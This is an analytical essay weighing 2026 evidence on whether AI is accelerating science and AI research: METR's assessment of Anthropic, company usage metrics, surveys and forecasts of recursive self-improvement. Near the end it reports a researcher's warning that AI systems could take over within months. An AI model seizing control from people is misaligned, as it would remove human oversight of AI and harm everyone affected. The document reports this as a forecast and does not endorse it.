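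A fixed list of problems gives a better idea of the success rate. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program that can check an answer. AI had solved three by 31 July 2026, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI rated two of those results "moderately interesting" and one "solid". This record is much less impressive than a list of successes alone would suggest, although AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since July.

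The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky accepts that AI might have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he says people had named this one in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. He is right that nobody chose the problem after seeing the answer. But the proof comes from a field where a computer can check the work, so it is much better evidence about mathematics than about biology or choosing research directions.

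Easy checking also distorts comparisons between fields. Suppose AI had equally good ideas in mathematics and medicine this year. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof in a day, while a promising drug might need eight years of trials and approval. Mathematics would therefore dominate the list of AI discoveries for years.

Companies could make their successes easier to interpret by registering each attempt in advance, with its budget and test of success, as drug developers do with clinical trials. Anthropic published the number of failed ideas from Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, but only after that attempt had produced something worth announcing.

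## Records from inside AI companies

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build the most advanced models, because their researchers get new models before the public does and use them on real projects. For this feedback to occur, researchers have to hand work to AI, the AI has to do it well enough to be useful, and that work has to make the next models improve faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released figures, but most measure how much people use AI, and very few measure how fast the models improve.

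### Agents in OpenAI's research organization

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measures AI use by running time and by spending. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person in the research organization worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November, when OpenAI published a second report of the same title, the median had reached $2,400.

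A fourfold rise in spending within a few months shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much the agents achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours fixing a bug the whole team was stuck on. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly points out that the 3.1 figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

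Success rates are better evidence of useful work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) also reports the October figure. But in the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

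Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated only these two kinds of task, the same agents would succeed at 68% of them when monitoring made up 80% of the total, but at 36% when it made up 20%.

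The agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% while OpenAI's researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hold the rate down, so the rise may understate how much the agents improved. But researchers also learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those, which would tend to raise the rate. The September figures also exclude tasks with unclear outcomes, and much of the work on frontier problems has an unclear outcome.

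OpenAI has some evidence that AI help matters. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without AI help.

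High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. This is consistent with people still setting the priorities, but it is weak evidence, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while coding one can take thousands of lines.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. Because they found other uses for the chips so quickly, OpenAI probably has more experiments waiting than it has computing power to run.

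OpenAI's November report lists lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as "outputs". Only the index measures the models. Code and experiments are inputs to developing the next model, and many of them never contribute to it.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

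The 80% figure is only Claude's share of the lines of code. If Claude used four lines where an engineer would have used one, its share would rise without the software getting any better. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

Engineers also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they should not count as four years of research saved.

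Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff must be getting done if they really produce eight times as much code. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up anything else. In the simplest economic model,

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa found that the uplift hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and discussion. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time on it once it became easy. To have produced eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day on it and need to code only about five times as fast, and the uplift is 2.9.

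The estimated uplift depends more on the quality of the eightfold figure than on the choice of model. In METR's early trial with open-source developers, tasks done with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as tasks done without it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a central value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa also expects AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, the estimated uplift is 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write barely useful programs because AI makes it easy, or code more than they should because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

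The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is higher than any of these estimates. It was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in the company's research teams. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered this very unlikely, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

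Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck. Anthropic says that its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that they come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Good research depends on picking the right experiments, and Anthropic also has some evidence on whether AI can do this. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

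The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. So although the agents did excellent work on the problem they had, the company got much less out of it than one would expect from the 97%. Records of completed tasks can't be used to measure how often this happens.

Anthropic also found moments when its researchers had gone off course during an investigation, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which was given the outcome of the investigation, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice in 51% of 129 cases, and the later Mythos Preview did so in 64%. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model that simply suggested something different from what the researcher did would also do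 better on the first set of cases than on the second. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more encouraging because it compares two models on the same cases.

Anthropic thinks AI could greatly speed up its research even if the AI never acquires good judgement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. If Anthropic is right, this supports the claim about AI research but not the claim about frontier science and engineering.

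### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

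This is the clearest example of heavy AI use without faster progress. AI may still have contributed, because ideas get harder to find. With the values used earlier for the basic equation (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5), each doubling of software efficiency needs about 78% more research input than the last to arrive as quickly. AI could be supplying much of that increase.

That might explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded so different a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, a looser definition than the one used here. AI can be a major cause of progress even if that progress is no faster than before. Progress may also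 have sped up after the October report, or he may have been less careful in the interview than the company was in its report. Neither statement included enough data for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether models are improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The data covered the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

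The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its own research for months without the public knowing it exists. Anthropic told METR when each one had become available to most employees, so METR could place it on the same timeline as the public models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't test the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's scores.

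Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
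| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from choices such as how to spread the difficulty of tasks along the scale, which is least certain for the hardest tests. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects what the benchmarks can establish.

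Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes two explanations METR offered for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may be understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading and 1.9 the better estimate.

On public models alone, Anthropic's index could be read as jumping once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise rising at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out this reading, and says that including the latest ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

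In either version, the index rises along a straight line after the change. An intelligence explosion would make it keep getting steeper. About a year of data from one company is probably too little to show such a curve, so the assessment is much better evidence of a single speedup in progress than of compounding gains.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

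METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's finding. This redaction matters especially for the feedback claim because models of recursive self-improvement differ most about bottlenecks.

Salvaggio criticizes the redactions too. His objection that skill at checkable tasks needn't carry over to the rest of research applies directly to this assessment, and METR accepts much of that objection. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. It also said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described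 early signs that it might soon. An index of benchmark results can't establish how well a model would choose a research direction.

### What sped Anthropic up

More training compute reliably makes models better, but steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in the index. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster rise only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and confidently ruled this out.

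The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year in METR's graph, up from about 15. Cunningham and colleagues associate each doubling of training compute with about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, the extra 14 points would take about three additional doublings every year. By this rough calculation, a company that had been tripling its training compute each year would have had to start multiplying it by about 25 to explain the faster rise. METR would almost certainly have noticed such a change in the company's own records.

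Research compute is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If effective labour and research compute both doubled, progress would double, and the extra compute would account for nearly half of the increase. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than 50% after allowing for research compute, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

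Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, one could also credit AI with the benefit of those chips. But the distinction matters for predicting or slowing the process, because if chips account for half the acceleration, a chip shortage could end much of it. Tadepalli concludes that his estimate strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

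METR described its 80% figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This is hard to reconcile with a straight line on the graph. If other causes first doubled the rate of progress and AI then added a lot more, the line should have steepened again in 2026. If AI explains most of the acceleration now, either the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the scores are too noisy to show the second change. The evidence Anthropic redacted may support METR's view.

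nostalgebraist developed a related objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

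This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does, and in both, AI assistance wasn't the main cause at first. But it doesn't explain as well why the faster pace would last, unless reasoning training keeps producing gains as companies do more of it. METR had separate figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, so it could have noticed a surge in that compute. An improvement in how well Anthropic used it would have been harder to see.

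### From acceleration to researcher uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't enlarge.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that research compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so that only labour speeds up. Suppose also that better software used to account for half of all progress and larger training runs for the other half, and that the training half continues at its old pace. Then the effect of AI assistance would be:

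| Researcher uplift | Speed-up in software progress | Acceleration of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, Kwa's figure of 2.8 would account for much less than a twofold acceleration, and even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would fall short. The higher figures do have some support. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since employees voted with emoji and people have misjudged such gains before.

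METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's two estimates that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the method used in the table, that speedup requires an uplift of about five.

The required uplift is sensitive to the assumptions. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.55, a twofold acceleration of all progress would require an uplift of about 4.8 instead of 7.4. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power, as Tadepalli suspects, the required uplift would be smaller still. The records from Anthropic can therefore be consistent with one another only if its researchers became far more productive between March and October, or if something besides AI caused much of the acceleration.

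### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Progress crosses the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if it reaches twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra explains that Anthropic only has to expect such a doubling, but a doubling caused by faster growth in computing power or other inputs doesn't count.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure and gave a central estimate of just under two times as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate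 that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

Given so much uncertainty, "about two" would have been more informative than "not yet two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

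By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. The disagreement is partly about the threshold's wording. The estimate of 1.7 falls short if AI's own contribution has to reach two, but METR's central estimates are enough if total progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. The baseline also matters, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR measured from a period that may have been slow for Anthropic.

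Kwa had raised a different worry in July, before METR's assessment. He calculated that if the threshold counts only AI's effect on research, researchers might need an uplift of about 3.5 to reach it, which he thought would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. If research compute grew eightfold over the same period, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would already be about five times as fast when the threshold was reached. The threshold could therefore give a late warning even if it worked as Anthropic wrote it.

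### Why the companies' records differ

All three companies use AI heavily in their research, but their rates of progress look quite different:

| Company | AI's part in the work | Rate of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) | About doubled in 2024 and roughly steady since, according to nostalgebraist |
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code (May 2026) | About 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 |
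| Google DeepMind | Most production code, with people involved in about 88% of changes | No significant speed-up (October 2026) |

Some of the difference may come from measurement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own indexes, and in METR's alternative analyses, changing only the method can change the result from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. The companies also count different things as AI's share of the work. An outside team has examined Anthropic's records in depth, while the other two companies' figures are self-reported.

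The companies may also have given researchers very different amounts of computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company growing that fast can buy chips and hire people much faster than its rivals, so its progress could speed up even if AI helped researchers equally at every company.

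Another possibility is that Anthropic's AI may really be more useful for research, or its staff may have learned to use it better. This explanation would matter most for the feedback claim, but we can't tell from these records whether it or one of the others is right. Considering Anthropic's incentives doesn't help much either. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared, and investors may welcome rapid progress, but a company that says its AI is speeding up its own development also invites regulation.

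Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work, which is easier than discovering them. If each company sped up once, at a different time, progress at the frontier accelerated much less than Anthropic's did. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has now taken the lead from OpenAI, so it has less left to copy. If its models keep improving at the new rate through 2027, catching up will become a much less convincing explanation for its speedup.

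## Surveys and forecasts

AI companies keep detailed records of their own research, but nobody keeps similar records for science as a whole, so the evidence on how AI has changed laboratories and universities comes mostly from surveys of the people who work there. The evidence about future AI research consists of people's forecasts and their reasons for them.

### Seven hours saved and a longer queue

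Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who can do 40 hours' work in 33 can do about 21% more in a week. Checking the AI's output uses up some of that gain. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours, the gain falls to about 15%.

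About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

We would expect these answers if AI had sped up the thinking but not the testing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one in five works, so it makes two discoveries a month. If AI raises the number of ideas from ten to 100 a month and the lab picks ten at random, it still makes two discoveries and leaves 90 ideas untested. If AI could instead pick out ideas with an even chance of working, the same ten tests would produce five discoveries. A long queue of untested ideas therefore reduces the value of new ideas and increases the value of judging well which ones to test.

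Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team hadn't examined the quality of the queued ideas, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A backlog can also grow because a lab has lost staff or funding, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI. The time savings are uncertain too, since people can feel faster with AI while working more slowly, as developers did in METR's first trial.

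Scientists also face many constraints besides testing. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, physical experimentation and data collection was the most common answer when scientists named their main constraint, but only 24% gave it (30% in the physical sciences and engineering).

### Which problems scientists use AI for

Sina also reports that scientists spend about a fifth of the time they save with AI on harder, frontier problems, which would be less than an hour and a half a week. More than 60% said AI had helped them take on broader or more ambitious topics. Yet nearly half said it encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to try risky, unexplored ones.

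Usage data fit the more cautious answers. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions with Claude, which found that scientists used AI most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they called hardest. This counts somewhat against the frontier claim for the AI of 2026. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since scientists may avoid using AI on their hardest problems because it isn't yet good enough to help.

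In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme for academics, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the scientists imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 72% thought AI would bring it forward by at least three years, making it at least 1.4 times as fast. About 22% thought AI would bring it forward by seven to ten years, making it at least 3.3 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would bring the discovery forward by nine years, so at most about 22% of these scientists expected that much.

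The same scientists estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. For a 40-hour week, that would be a saving of 36 hours, about five times what Codreanu and colleagues found. Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI averaged the estimates over eight kinds of research work, and scientists also spend time on other things.

Part of this enthusiasm probably comes from who answered. OpenAI's 251 respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then opted into a survey about AI. Codreanu and colleagues used online panels, which Hall points out may also overrepresent frequent users. Enthusiasm was much lower in a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide cited by Aiken et al. (2026). In that survey, 58% of researchers used AI tools, but only 22% of those in the United States thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

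### What AI researchers think of an intelligence explosion

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, which milestones would signal one, and what companies and governments should do about it.

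Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

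The two groups also explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong. Academics work in a field with a history of unfulfilled promises, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the divide even if no one changed their mind.

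The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. This makes some answers hard to interpret, because exponential growth doesn't require each improvement to come faster than the last. If AI's efficiency doubles every year, it grows exponentially but the doubling time stays constant, which is the r = 1 case in the basic model. Someone who expected this could reasonably have answered either yes or no.

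The sample is also a poor guide to the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 didn't take part. The share of all invitees who considered automated AI research an urgent risk could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 did, to 97%, if all of them did. Seven interviewees came from searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through recommendations and personal contacts. Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus. The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the number on each side.

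### A pilot with trained forecasters

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions.

METR measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses and halves the amount its algorithms need for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

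The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked what probability they would give if AI outperformed human researchers in tests on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. So most of the disagreement about acceleration was over whether AI would become that capable. Either group would have learned little from AI scoring above human performance on a set of day-long tasks, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

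Oddly, the experts' median hardly rose, perhaps because most of them already expected AI to pass such a test. But with eight people, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one or two changed answers can move it a lot or hide a shift among the others. METR also found signs that participants understood the questions differently. When METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above one half, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

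The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to make such events less likely, much as Jones's model predicts for work outside a computer.

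### Forecasts for 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). He didn't expect it in 2026. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

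| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark (2026) | AI able to build its successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None given, as this is a goal |
| METR's experts (2025) | Six years of progress in two | End of 2028 | 20% |
| METR's superforecasters (2025) | Six years of progress in two | End of 2028 | 8% |

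The superforecasters are the most useful sceptics to compare with Clark because they had the same deadline and have a record of accuracy. But the event they forecast is much harder to achieve in time. The two-year period has to end before 2029, so a steady threefold pace would have to begin by the start of 2027, and a later start would require a faster pace. If an AI built its own successor in December 2028, Clark would be right even if the threefold acceleration had not happened. Someone could therefore consistently give 60% to Clark's event and 8% to the superforecasters' event.

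Clark, like Anthropic, argues that AI research is mostly engineering, and he cites AI's rapid improvement at that work. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another test, in which AI fine-tunes small models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had fine-tuned.

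Clark's own main doubt is about originality, because he didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas. He noted that people still cited Move 37, a surprising move in a 2016 game of Go, as the standard example of machine creativity. The AI-generated ideas behind the spanning tree result have since weakened that doubt for mathematics, but not for AI research, where nobody has shown publicly that AI came up with anything comparable to the transformer. Clark thinks AI could automate its own development without such ideas, but more slowly.

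The superforecasters made their estimates before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so they might give a higher figure now. But that finding alone wouldn't settle their question, because two years at 1.9 times the old pace amount to 3.8 years of progress, not six, and METR's figure covers only one company and uses a different baseline.

Several forecasters revised their views after METR's assessment, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a longtime researcher on AI risk, said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

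### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that extended the trend in time horizons have been fairly accurate. In 2025, one company researcher told Field and colleagues to expect a doubling about every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which would put it around spring 2027. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current doubling rate, they would reach 40 hours in early 2027, slightly ahead of that guess.

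Cotra was more optimistic. Clark cites her view that it wasn't unreasonable to expect 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. At the same rate, public models would go from 27 hours in November to 100 hours around June 2027. Unreleased models may be further ahead, and METR has moved to harder tasks, so her forecast may have been off by less than half a year.

Forecasts of single breakthroughs have done much worse. For example, forecasters missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by about nine years. They had no gradual trend to extend, since the problem was either solved or not.

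Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research are harder to grade. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That looks too low for Anthropic, where METR's estimates imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But if Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the speed-up from AI there could be below 1.4 times. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Greenblatt's forecast may have been too low for Anthropic but roughly right for the industry.

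OpenAI's research intern is a different case because OpenAI both set the goal and judged that it had met it. In October, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Managers could disagree about whether that is good enough for an intern.

### Who answers and what they stand to gain

In *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it. His company, Anthropic, benefits if investors believe that its AI will soon do most AI research. Anthropic's wording is more careful than his forecast. It says recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

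These interests are a reason to discount Clark's 60% estimate more than the evidence he gives for it, because other people can check most of that evidence. Company staff also know things that outsiders don't, because they work with unreleased models. Their greater confidence could come from that knowledge, from their financial interests, or from the beliefs that led them to join. Interviews can't separate these causes. Academics also have an interest in being skeptical if taking an intelligence explosion seriously would damage their reputations.

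Google and OpenAI sell AI to scientists, so both have an interest in surveys that find large benefits. Google's researchers nevertheless published the figures on backlogs and checking, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. Those findings are more credible because they seem to work against Google's interest, although they might not hurt a company that plans to sell automated laboratories.

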